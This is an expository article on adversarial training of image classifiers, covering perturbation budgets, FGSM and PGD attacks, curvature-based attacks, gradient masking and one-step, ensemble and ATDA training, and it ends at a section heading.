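# How adversarially trained image classifiers withstand first-order and second-order attacks

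## Perturbation budgets, gradient attacks and curvature

Adversarial training is a way to make an image classifier harder to fool. A classifier, here a neural network that assigns each image to one of a fixed set of classes, normally learns from ordinary labelled images. In adversarial training it learns from images that an attack algorithm has altered to make it err, paired with their correct labels. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates attacks on spam filters to 2004 and an effective method of attacking neural networks to 2013. It lists adversarial training among the most promising countermeasures, but notes that researchers have often published defences tested only against weak attacks, which stronger attacks then broke.

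The measured benefit of adversarial training depends on the attack used to test it. In *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested four versions of the method on handwritten digits: Madry adversarial training, TRADES, ensemble adversarial training and ATDA. One of their networks classified more than 90% of the test images correctly under one attack and none under another, although both attacks had the same limit on how much they could change an image. Interpreting these results requires understanding how that limit works and how each attack searches within it.

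### Adversarial examples and attackers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model err. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) gives the usual formal definition: an altered image x′ is adversarial for an original x with true label y if the classifier's most probable class for x′ is not y and the distance between x and x′ is at most ε (epsilon), the perturbation budget. A targeted attack must also produce one particular wrong class. The definition assumes that changes within the budget are too small to alter what the image shows, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) explains.

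Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly after a stated attack with a stated budget. Clean accuracy is the same share without an attack. Robust accuracy is an average, and *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a score of 90% gives no information about the images easiest to attack.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker can read the model's weights and compute its gradients, while a black-box attacker can only submit images and see the output. Black-box attacks are called score-based if the output includes the model's confidence in each class, and decision-based if it is only the predicted label. Few real attackers have white-box access, but researchers usually assume it. Carlini and colleagues justify this with Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should stay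 secure even when its design is public. A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box one, but the converse does not hold.

Most of the experiments use two datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks.

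### The l2 and l-infinity budgets

An MNIST image is a list of 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white), so a change to it, written δ, is also a list of 784 numbers. The l-infinity norm of δ is the largest absolute value in the list. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squares. An l-infinity budget lets every pixel change a little, while an l2 budget limits only the overall length of δ, so the attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels.

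Li and colleagues used budgets of 0.3 in l-infinity and 4.0 in l2 for MNIST. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white exceeds the l-infinity budget but has an l2 size of only 1, well within the l2 budget. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 stays within the l-infinity budget but has an l2 size of 8.4, more than twice the l2 budget.

| Change to an MNIST image | l-infinity norm | l2 norm | Within l-infinity 0.3? | Within l2 4.0? |
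|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 in all 784 pixels | 0.3 | 0.3 × 28 = 8.4 | yes | no |
| 16 pixels from black to white | 1.0 | 4.0 | no | yes |
| 64 pixels from black to mid-grey | 0.5 | 4.0 | no | yes |
| 0.3 in 177 pixels | 0.3 | 3.99 | yes | yes |
| 0.14 in all 784 pixels | 0.14 | 3.92 | yes | yes |

The l-infinity region is a 784-dimensional cube and the l2 region is a ball, and neither contains the other. The cube's corners are more than twice the ball's radius from the center, and the ball extends past the cube's faces. A network could therefore be perfectly robust in one region and have adversarial examples throughout the part of the other that lies outside it.

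Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) note in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that MNIST images are nearly binary, with each pixel roughly "ink" or "no ink". Under an l-infinity budget of 0.3, an ink pixel stays at 0.7 or above and a blank one at 0.3 or below, so a classifier that first rounded every pixel to 0 or 1 would undo almost any permitted change. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) remark in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that beyond 0.5 the attacker can turn the whole image a uniform grey, and no classifier could then identify the digit. Rounding doesn't give the same protection under the l2 budget, because sixteen pixels can flip completely.

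CIFAR-10 budgets are much smaller. The common l-infinity limit is 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, or about 0.031 on the 0 to 1 scale. Each image has 3,072 values (three colours for each pixel), so changing every value by 0.031 gives a perturbation with an l2 length of about 1.7.

Carlini and colleagues concede that budgets of this kind match real threats poorly, since a real attacker may rotate a picture or put a sticker on a road sign. They defend the budgets as well-defined test cases that a model almost certainly has to pass to withstand anything more realistic. They also treat the stated budget as part of a defence's claim. If a defence is claimed to be robust only in l2, an l-infinity attack on it may be informative, but it does not refute the claim.

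### The min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a single optimisation problem:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, S for the set of changes within the budget, and E for the average over images x with labels y. L is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the permitted change that increases the loss most on each image. The trainer chooses weights that keep the average of these worst-case losses low, which is the outer minimisation.

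The formula is attractive because if the loss is small for every δ in S, no permitted attack can work. In practice, nobody can solve the inner problem exactly while training a network of useful size, because the loss as a function of the image has many separate peaks. Training therefore uses the output of a particular attack in place of the true maximum, which lowers the loss at the points that attack finds. The loss may stay high elsewhere in S, and most disputes about adversarial training are about how high it stays.

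### One gradient step, and many

The standard attacks are first-order, meaning that only the gradient guides them. The gradient g is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each pixel. For a small change, the loss is approximately linear:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + gᵀδ

where gᵀδ is the sum, over all pixels, of slope times change. Suppose each pixel may change by at most ε. To make the sum as large as possible, move every pixel by the full ε in the direction of its slope. Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

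x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

Under the same approximation, the best change within an l2 budget ε is along the gradient g, which gives x′ = x + ε · g / ‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the gradient's l2 length.

The sign step does so much damage because small changes to many pixels add up. In a linear model with n inputs and an average weight of size m, it shifts the output by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels while the l-infinity norm stays at ε. For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, FGSM finds the most harmful perturbation within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell threes from sevens, and FGSM with a budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. For a deep network, the linear approximation may hold only close to the original image, but FGSM moves to the edge of the allowed region in one step. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*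 (2016), a paper on stronger attacks, stresses that FGSM was designed for speed rather than for the best result.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. For the l-infinity norm the update is

x(t+1) = Π [ x(t) + α · sign(g(t)) ]

and for the l2 norm it is

x(t+1) = Π [ x(t) + α · g(t) / ‖g(t)‖ ]

where α is the step size, g(t) is the gradient at the current image, and Π is the projection, which returns any image that has left the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. In l-infinity the projection clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. In l2 it shrinks the whole change until its length is ε. A last clip keeps the pixels between 0 and 1. The attack climbs the loss, so "descent" is a misnomer that survives because one can also describe it as descent on the negative loss.

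A two-pixel image can illustrate one step of the attack. In this example, the original image is (0.50, 0.40), the budget is 0.3 and the step size is 0.2. Earlier steps have moved the image to (0.70, 0.48), where the gradient is (3, 4).

- In l-infinity, both slopes are positive, so both pixels rise by 0.2, to (0.90, 0.68). The first pixel may not exceed 0.80, and the projection clips it. The result is (0.80, 0.68).
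- In l2, the gradient has length 5, so the step is 0.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.12, 0.16) and leads to (0.82, 0.64). The total change is now (0.32, 0.24), with length 0.40. The projection multiplies it by 0.75, which gives (0.24, 0.18), and the image becomes (0.74, 0.58).

Both versions discard the gradient's size and keep only its signs or direction. Rony and colleagues explain that this helps because no single step size would suit the raw gradient throughout an attack. A trained network often gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, so the loss starts near zero and then rises by several orders of magnitude during the attack.

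For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues ran 40 gradient steps of size 0.01 under a perturbation budget of 0.3. For CIFAR-10, they trained with 7 steps of size 2 under a budget of 8. They started each run at a random point inside the region allowed by the budget.

### Curvature

The gradient gives the slope at one point. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels, describes how that slope changes nearby. Adding it to the linear approximation gives the second-order Taylor expansion, from which *Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Learning* (2022) derives its attack:

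L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

A second-order attack uses the last term or is designed to approximate it. The term matters most where the gradient is zero. For example, the function L(u, v) = 2u² − v² has gradient (4u, −2v), which is zero at (0, 0). At that point, a sign step is zero and a normalised step would divide zero by zero, so PGD does not move. Yet moving 0.3 along u raises the loss by 2 × 0.09 = 0.18. The Hessian can be used to find this direction. Its diagonal entries are 4 and −2, so the loss curves upward along u and downward along v.

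When the gradient is zero and the budget is an l2 length ε, the change that most increases the second-order approximation of the loss points along the eigenvector of the Hessian H with the largest eigenvalue λ. The loss curves upward most steeply in this direction, and the gain is ½λε². Li and colleagues based their case for a second-order attack on this argument. Computing the eigenvectors takes time that grows with the cube of the number of pixels, so their S-O attack approximates the direction by averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image.

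However, a small shift in the starting point can prevent an exact stall. If PGD starts at (0.01, 0.01) in the same example, the gradient is (0.04, −0.02), and sign steps of 0.01 carry u to 0.3 in 29 steps. This is one reason for PGD's random start.

Repeated gradient steps also pick up curvature without anyone computing a Hessian. *Why Adversarial Training of ReLU Networks Is Difficult?* (2022) works out the total change after m plain gradient steps of size α, with no sign, normalisation or projection. To a first approximation it is

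δ ≈ α [ I + (I + αH) + … + (I + αH)^(m−1) ] g

where I is the identity matrix. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the sum multiplies the gradient by ((1 + αλ)^m − 1) / λ. With 40 steps of 0.01 that factor is 0.95 for λ = 4, 0.40 where the loss is flat, and 0.28 for λ = −2. The label "first-order" thus describes what an attack computes at each step. It does not mean that curvature has no effect on where the attack ends up.

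The networks in question have a Hessian of a special kind. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018), in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*, studied networks built from linear layers and ReLU units, which pass positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The class scores of such a network are piecewise linear in the pixels. With the cross-entropy loss this gives, almost everywhere,

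H = Jᵀ ( diag(p) − ppᵀ ) J

where J holds the slopes of the class scores and p the predicted probabilities. It follows that H has no negative eigenvalues and that its rank is at most the number of classes. On MNIST the loss can therefore curve along at most 10 of the 784 independent directions at any point, and the downward bend along v in the example above cannot occur.

With only two classes, the formula leaves even less room for a second-order attack. Both the gradient and the Hessian then depend on the same vector, the slopes of the difference between the two class scores. The Hessian is zero wherever the gradient is zero, and elsewhere the loss curves only along the gradient. With ten classes, the loss can curve in other directions, but the gradient and Hessian still shrink together as the network becomes more confident in the correct class. The Taylor argument for second-order attacks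 assumes that the gradient vanishes while the Hessian remains substantial, which needs to be shown for ReLU networks.

The formula holds only "almost everywhere" because it excludes the kinks where a ReLU unit switches on or off. The slope of the loss jumps at a kink, but the Hessian on either side does not reflect the jump. Yao and colleagues therefore warn that the loss is not convex, even though the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues. An attack that compares or averages gradients at separate points can detect these jumps.

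An attack that uses the Hessian can be weaker than one that uses only the gradient. Yao and colleagues tried a Newton-type step, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian. On an ordinarily trained MNIST network with 99.32% clean accuracy, a single normalised gradient step in l2 cut accuracy to 14.32%, while the Newton-type step cut it only to 33.21%. On CIFAR-10, the gradient step cut accuracy to 12.37% and the Newton-type step to 22.93%. Yao and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the Hessian's low rank, which makes inverting it numerically unstable. Dividing by the curvature also hurts the attacker by shrinking the step in the directions where the loss bends upward most.

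### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients fail to guide an attack to adversarial examples that exist within the perturbation budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes it as a local gradient that does not usefully align with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. The loss surface of the defence it examined was so spiky that plain gradient steps got stuck at local peaks and dips. Gradients can also be zero, which *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers that read marked ballots, traces to floating-point rounding after the networks' confidence in their answers had become total. In both cases, the attack becomes harder but the set of adversarial examples does not shrink.

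Attacks that don't use the model's gradients can test for gradient masking. They have less information than white-box attacks, so they should normally do worse, and Carlini and colleagues treat the opposite result as strong evidence of masking. This check is still routine. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that a black-box attack on a CIFAR-10 network was weaker than three white-box ones, as expected. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares PGD with SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from differences in the loss between pairs of nearby points. SPSA was weaker than PGD on every type of model except one, and the paper concludes that only that type masks its gradients.

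When SPSA beats PGD, PGD has clearly missed some adversarial examples. It is much less safe to draw a conclusion when SPSA loses, because it may simply have searched badly. In these experiments, SPSA drew 16 samples for each gradient estimate, on images with 784 pixels.

### Why a score under attack is an upper bound

A model's true robust accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly under every change within the budget. One successful attack proves that an image is outside that share, but an image that the model classifies correctly under one attack might still be misclassified under another. The measured accuracy is therefore equal to or higher than the true robust accuracy.

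Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, make the same point in terms of loss. They call the gap between the true worst-case loss and the loss that a given attack achieves the model's "obscurity" to that attack. Unlike sampling error, which can push a score either way and shrinks with a larger test set, obscurity always makes the model look more robust than it is, and adding test images does not remove it. Their gradient-free attacks cut accuracy under attack from 75% to below 10% for one CIFAR-10 defence, and from 75% to 0% for one ImageNet defence. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which started at 47%, they did not establish a sizeable gap.

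Running several different attacks, and counting an image as robust only if every attack fails on it, gives a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy. AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks from 2020, standardises this procedure. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that a model is no more robust if finding an adversarial example for it takes ten seconds instead of one.

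A lower bound requires a proof. Programs called verifiers can prove, for some networks and images, that no change within the budget alters the prediction. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) gives both bounds for an MNIST network on 300 images with an l-infinity budget of 0.2. The verifier proved 83.33% of the images robust and 86.00% survived PGD, so between 250 and 258 of them are robust. For some small networks, *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) reports either a proof or an adversarial example for every test image, which makes the two bounds equal. Carlini and colleagues note that verifying even a modestly sized network is often computationally infeasible if it was not designed with verification in mind. In those cases, the upper bound from attacks is the only figure available.

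## One-step adversarial training, ensemble training and ATDA, 2014 to 2018

The earliest form of adversarial training for neural networks used FGSM, the cheapest attack available. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues found that an undefended network misclassified 89.4% of their FGSM images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. They proposed training on such images alongside the clean ones, with the loss

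w · L(θ, x, y) + (1 − w) · L(θ, x + ε · sign(g), y)

where w, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the clean image. The trainer recomputes the gradient g from the current weights at every update, so the altered images change as the network learns. This takes one extra gradient computation per update, whereas PGD training takes one for every step of the attack. The saving made FGSM attractive for large datasets, but it also meant that the defence relied on the slope of the loss at a single point.

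### High scores against FGSM, zero against PGD

An FGSM-trained network's accuracy against FGSM can far exceed its robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples with an l-infinity budget of 8. It correctly classified 90.3% of clean images, 95.1% of FGSM images and 0.0% of PGD images. A large MNIST network trained the same way with a budget of 0.3 scored 92.9%, 99.9% and 0.0% respectively. Changing the network's size did not change its accuracy against PGD. An ordinary wide CIFAR-10 network, trained without adversarial examples, scored 3.5% against PGD, so FGSM training slightly reduced accuracy against that attack.

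Both networks were more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, which is evidence that the attack failed. Mądry and colleagues also tested the wide network on FGSM images made on an ordinarily trained network of the same design. These cut its accuracy to 53.7%, although they were made without any information about its weights. PGD images made on a second FGSM-trained network, with a different random initialisation, cut it to 0.0%.

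The same problem had already appeared on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained Inception v3, a large image classifier, with a one-step attack called Step-LL. Unlike FGSM, Step-LL pushes the image towards the class to which the network gives the lowest probability. They replaced half of each batch of 32 images with attacked versions and drew a new budget of up to 16 (on the 0 to 255 scale) for each one, because a network trained at a single budget became robust only at that budget. At a budget of 16, adversarial training raised accuracy against Step-LL from 29.5% to 73.9%. Against an iterated version of the same attack, the adversarially trained network scored 1.5% and the ordinary one 0.7%.

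How badly one-step training fails depends on the budget. Mądry and colleagues explain that when ε is small, the loss is often close to linear across the permitted region. FGSM then finds points near those PGD finds, so it is a reasonable attack to train on. Results in *Improving the Generalization of Adversarial Training with Domain Adaptation* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2018) fit this explanation. After FGSM training on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4, half the usual size, accuracy was 52.4% against FGSM and 49.5% against PGD. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, accuracy with a budget of 0.1 was 88.8% against FGSM and 7.4% against PGD. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) reports severe gradient masking from one-step training on ImageNet with a budget of 16, and similar trouble on CIFAR-10 at 12 or 16. Its remedy on ImageNet was to train with two steps of 8 instead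 of one step of 16.

### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested Inception v3 with FGSM, the network classified 76.6% of clean images correctly and 87.0% of attacked ones. They called this effect label leaking. FGSM uses the true label y to compute the pattern of +ε and −ε that it adds to an image. Because this pattern depends on the label and is simple and predictable, a network can learn to recognise the class from the pattern instead of from the picture. By their definition, a label has leaked if the network classifies the attacked image correctly when the attack uses the true label but incorrectly when it does not.

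Label leaking disappeared when Kurakin and colleagues used attacks that do not need the true label. When they trained and tested with one such attack, Step-LL, accuracy was 77.3% on clean images and 72.0% on attacked ones. Label leaking also disappeared with iterated attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied. Kurakin and colleagues recommended replacing the true label in FGSM with the class the network predicts, and many later papers adopted this change. They re-examined the MNIST classifier of Goodfellow and colleagues and found that it leaked at most 79 labels in 10,000, too few for anyone to have noticed.

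However, label leaking can't be the main reason that one-step training fails. The Inception network trained on Step-LL showed no leaking and still scored 1.5% against the iterated attack. Replacing the true label with the predicted one in FGSM also changes little on a dataset like MNIST, because the two labels match for about 99% of clean images.

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) found higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones even when the attack did not use true labels. The paper attributes this to the shape of the loss. After one-step training, the gradient quickly loses its correlation with the gradient at the original image as one moves away from that image, and the correlation can even become slightly negative. A full step along the original gradient may then pass over a small rise in the loss and end at a point where the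 loss is lower than at the original image. This explanation does not require the network to decode anything from the perturbation.

### The degenerate minimum

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, gave a more general account. FGSM training minimises the loss at one point, the image x_FGSM that the attack returns. A robust network achieves this by having a low loss everywhere in the permitted region S:

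L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ≈ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ 0

But a flexible network can also reach a degenerate minimum, where the loss is low at the point that the attack returns and high elsewhere:

L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ≪ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)

The training loss can be equally small in both cases, so it gives the trainer no reason to prefer the robust network.

For example, suppose an image has one pixel, which may change by up to 0.3 in either direction. The loss is 4 at −0.3, falls to almost zero at −0.01, rises slightly until +0.01, and falls back to almost zero by +0.3. The slope is positive at the original image, so FGSM moves the pixel to +0.3, where the loss is almost zero. Training on that image then has almost nothing to correct, even though the loss at −0.3 is 4. PGD started at the original image gets stuck at the small peak at +0.01. If PGD starts at a random point instead,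 nearly half of the possible starting points are below −0.01, and from there it climbs to the loss of 4 at −0.3.

If this account is right, one-step training should weaken the one-step attack as well as teach the network to resist it. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on the Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had adversarially trained. Step-LL reached on average 19% of the loss that an iterated attack found on an ordinary Inception v3, but 7% on the adversarially trained one. For one MNIST architecture, the ratio fell from 17% to 0%. Step-LL images made on the trained network were also weaker against other networks. An undefended Inception v4 classified 68.9% of them correctly, compared with 60.8% of images made on an ordinary Inception v3.

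The most direct test was R+Step-LL, an attack that uses half of its budget on a random step away from the original image and the other half on a Step-LL step. It cut the trained network's accuracy to 35.2%, compared with 73.4% for plain Step-LL. An attack with two gradient steps cut accuracy only to 41.7%, so for this network a random first step was more effective than one that followed the gradient at the original image.

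Tramèr and colleagues also checked whether the loss had become flat near the images, and found that it had not. The average gradient was larger in the adversarially trained network (0.17) than in the ordinary one (0.10). They argue that the gradient is a poor guide for the attack because the loss curves sharply near the image. Li and colleagues instead assumed a vanishing gradient when they argued for a second-order attack.

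Testing with a random first step can miss a degenerate minimum, though. The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 95.0% against FGSM with a random start, almost the same as against plain FGSM, but 0.0% against PGD. Adding the random step to the training attack doesn't solve the problem either. An MNIST network that Tramèr and colleagues trained this way scored over 90% against the randomised attack but 18.0% against PGD with 20 steps.

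### Ensemble adversarial training

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the network being trained should not control the quality of its own training examples. Their method, ensemble adversarial training, works as follows:

1. Train several ordinary networks on clean images and freeze their weights. For one Inception v3 run these were another Inception v3 and a 50-layer ResNet.
2. For each batch of images, choose a source at random, either the network in training or one of the frozen networks.
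3. Compute a one-step attack on the source, and replace half of the batch with the attacked images. On ImageNet the attack was Step-LL with a budget of up to 16.
4. Update the network in training on the mixed batch, and repeat.

In ordinary FGSM training, the weights θ determine both the prediction and the gradient used to make the attacked image, so an update can lower the loss by making that gradient less useful for the attack. Ensemble training also uses images made with the gradients of frozen networks. Those gradients don't depend on θ, so the network in training can lower its loss on these images only by classifying them correctly. Ensemble training works as a defence because adversarial examples often transfer, which means that an image altered to fool one network tends to fool others. With two frozen networks, about a third of the attacked images still come from the network in training,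 so the attack is only partly independent of θ.

Tramèr and colleagues aimed for robustness against black-box attackers who prepare their images on another network without querying the target. They proved that if the network withstands the frozen models' attacks, its error under a future transferred attack is bounded, provided that the new attack does not differ too much from those used in training. The bound does not apply to attackers who can compute the network's own gradients.

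They transferred 20 attacks from networks not used in training and recorded the worst result. The table converts their error rates to accuracies.

| ImageNet network | Training | Clean | White-box Step-LL | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | ordinary | 78.0% | 30.4% | 48.8% |
| Inception v3 | Step-LL | 78.0% | 73.4% | 59.2% |
| Inception v3 | ensemble, 2 frozen networks | 76.4% | 70.0% | 66.0% |
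| Inception v3 | ensemble, 3 frozen networks | 75.8% | 56.7% | 66.6% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | ordinary | 80.4% | 49.3% | 55.6% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Step-LL | 80.2% | 78.6% | 65.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | ensemble, 2 frozen networks | 79.8% | 74.0% | 73.0% |

Ensemble training raised worst-case transfer accuracy by about seven percentage points over Step-LL training but slightly lowered accuracy on clean images. Adding a third frozen network helped very little, which suggests that generating attacks on networks other than the one being trained mattered more than varying the attacks.

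The Inception ResNet v2 network also came first of 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition at NIPS, a machine learning conference, with an average accuracy of 95.3% across all submitted attacks. The organisers had deliberately chosen easy images, and the attackers had no access to the defences. Defences with high averages could still be very weak against particular attacks, and the eventual winner, a different defence, scored only 11.8% against some of them.

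Ensemble training helped much less against white-box attacks. Tramèr and colleagues report that their ensemble-trained networks did not withstand iterated attacks or R+Step-LL, with error rates similar to those after Step-LL training. Rony and colleagues describe the method as giving some black-box robustness and no gain in white-box settings. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (Vivek and Babu, 2020) tested three versions of ensemble training on each dataset, using FGSM as the training attack. The table gives accuracy under white-box l-infinity PGD, with 100 steps on MNIST and 20 on the other two datasets.

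| Training method | MNIST, budget 0.3 | CIFAR-10, budget 8 | 100 ImageNet classes, budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| FGSM | 3.95% | 0.01% | 2.84% |
| Ensemble (three versions) | 0.05% to 0.34% | 0.85% to 7.11% | 2.92% to 3.56% |
| PGD | 91.18% | 47.92% | 33.72% |

On the ImageNet subset, ensemble training was barely better than FGSM training, and on MNIST it was worse. Song and colleagues also found it worse under PGD, by a few points on each of their four datasets. The MNIST figures are very far from the 90.2% that Li and colleagues report for an ensemble-trained network under l-infinity PGD with the same budget, so the two groups very probably did not train comparable networks.

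Ensemble training did reduce gradient masking, despite these low scores. On an ensemble-trained Inception v3, Step-LL again reached 13% to 18% of the loss found by an iterated attack, close to the 19% on an ordinary network. Two gradient steps also did better again than a random step followed by one gradient step. Ensemble training therefore restored useful gradients, but most of the adversarial examples they lead to remained.

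### ATDA

FGSM only produces images at the corners of the l-infinity cube, so a network trained on them gets no information about the rest of the permitted region. Song and colleagues addressed this with domain adaptation, a set of techniques for transferring what a model has learned from one kind of data to another, rather than with more varied attacks. Their method, adversarial training with domain adaptation (ATDA), treats the clean images as one domain and the attacked images as the other.

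The alignment takes place in the logits, the k class scores that the network computes just before it turns them into probabilities. The training loss is

C(clean) + C(attacked) + λ · (CORAL + MMD + margin)

where C is the usual classification loss and λ is 1/3 in all their experiments. The three terms in brackets are:

- CORAL, short for correlation alignment, compares how the scores vary together. It adds up the absolute differences between the covariance matrix of the clean logits and that of the attacked logits, and divides by k².
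- MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) compares the averages. It adds up the absolute differences between the mean clean logits and the mean attacked logits, and divides by k.
- The margin term uses the labels. The trainer keeps a running centre in logit space for each class. For every image and every wrong class, the term is ln(1 + exp(d − d′)), where d is the distance from the image's logits to the centre of its own class and d′ the distance to the centre of the wrong class.

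CORAL and MMD don't use labels, so both could be zero even if the model placed attacked images of sandals where clean images of boots should be. The margin term guards against this by pulling clean and attacked images of the same class towards one centre. In tests with parts of the loss removed, CORAL and MMD together produced most of the improvement, while the benefit of the margin term varied across datasets.

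ATDA trains on one-step FGSM examples made with the predicted class instead of the true label to avoid label leaking. Song and colleagues compared it with FGSM training and ensemble training on four datasets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. Each cell gives white-box accuracy against FGSM, then against PGD.

| Dataset and l-infinity budget | FGSM training | Ensemble training | ATDA |
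|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | 88.8% / 7.4% | 89.0% / 4.3% | 78.2% / 68.6% |
| SVHN, 0.02 | 52.1% / 44.4% | 47.1% / 34.4% | 57.2% / 53.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 52.4% / 49.5% | 46.7% / 43.5% | 60.7% / 58.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 4/255 | 17.7% / 18.0% | 12.5% / 13.5% | 29.3% / 26.2% |

Fashion-MNIST is the only one of the four datasets on which FGSM training collapsed. There, ATDA raised accuracy under PGD from 7.4% to 68.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 90.9% to 85.5%. The MMD distance between the logits of clean and FGSM images was 2.17 in an ordinary network, 5.35 after FGSM training and 0.005 after ATDA. The FGSM-trained network apparently processed FGSM images as a separate kind of input, which would explain why its success on them did not carry over to PGD images.

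These scores may overstate robustness. The CIFAR budgets were half the usual size, and even plain FGSM training holds up fairly well against PGD at such budgets. Song and colleagues also started PGD from the original image instead of a random point, which makes the attack more likely to get stuck on the kind of bump that one-step training produces. However, their randomised version of FGSM was weaker than PGD against ATDA on every dataset, so it gave no sign of a degenerate minimum.

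Under PGD attack, ATDA networks were less accurate than PGD-trained networks on Fashion-MNIST (68.6% against 76.5%) but more accurate on CIFAR-10 (58.1% against 53.0%). PGD training failed to converge on SVHN. Adding the ATDA terms to PGD training raised accuracy under PGD to 60.2% on CIFAR-10 and slightly lowered it on Fashion-MNIST. Li and colleagues later tested l-infinity versions of ensemble training and ATDA on MNIST against the S-O attack in l2, and both kept an accuracy of about 65%.

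### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training can end in a degenerate minimum. Later researchers tracked networks during training and found that they can reach it suddenly. *Fast is better than free* (2020) named this change catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy against PGD drops to 0%, even on the training images.

*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a typical case, in which a ResNet is trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8. At around epoch 13 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), its accuracy against 10-step PGD collapses while its accuracy against FGSM jumps. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) reports the same change at around epoch 30 for plain FGSM training and around epoch 180 for a faster variant. According to *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust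 features* (2022), robustness grows during the first epochs, then disappears within a few iterations as the loss suddenly becomes much less linear.

While training a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples, Vivek and Babu compared how much FGSM and PGD raised its loss. The increases were similar after 4,000 updates, but after 60,000, PGD found a much higher loss than FGSM. FGSM examples were therefore useful early in training and lost their value only when the network began to mask its gradients.

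Catastrophic overfitting raises accuracy against FGSM on both training and test images, so it doesn't produce the gap between them that reveals ordinary overfitting. Someone who monitors only FGSM accuracy on held-out images will mistake the collapse for an improvement. *Fast is better than free* suggests checking PGD accuracy on a small batch of training images and stopping when it falls, which recovers some of the lost robustness. It also reports that FGSM training can work, but that a collapse is more likely when the attack starts at the original image, when the step size is too large, or with certain learning-rate schedules or numbers of epochs.

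Researchers still disagree about the cause of catastrophic overfitting. *ZeroGrad* (2021) attributes it to tiny, fragile gradients. This is plausible because FGSM moves pixels that barely affect the loss as far as important ones, and a slight change in the weights can reverse the direction of those moves. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) attributes it to the narrow range of directions that a single step can take. It found that limiting the size of the weights delayed the problem, but that the problem could return at any point in training. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) places the cause in the weights themselves. *SORA* (2026) proposes second-order attacks as a remedy.

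## Madry adversarial training and TRADES, 2017 to 2019

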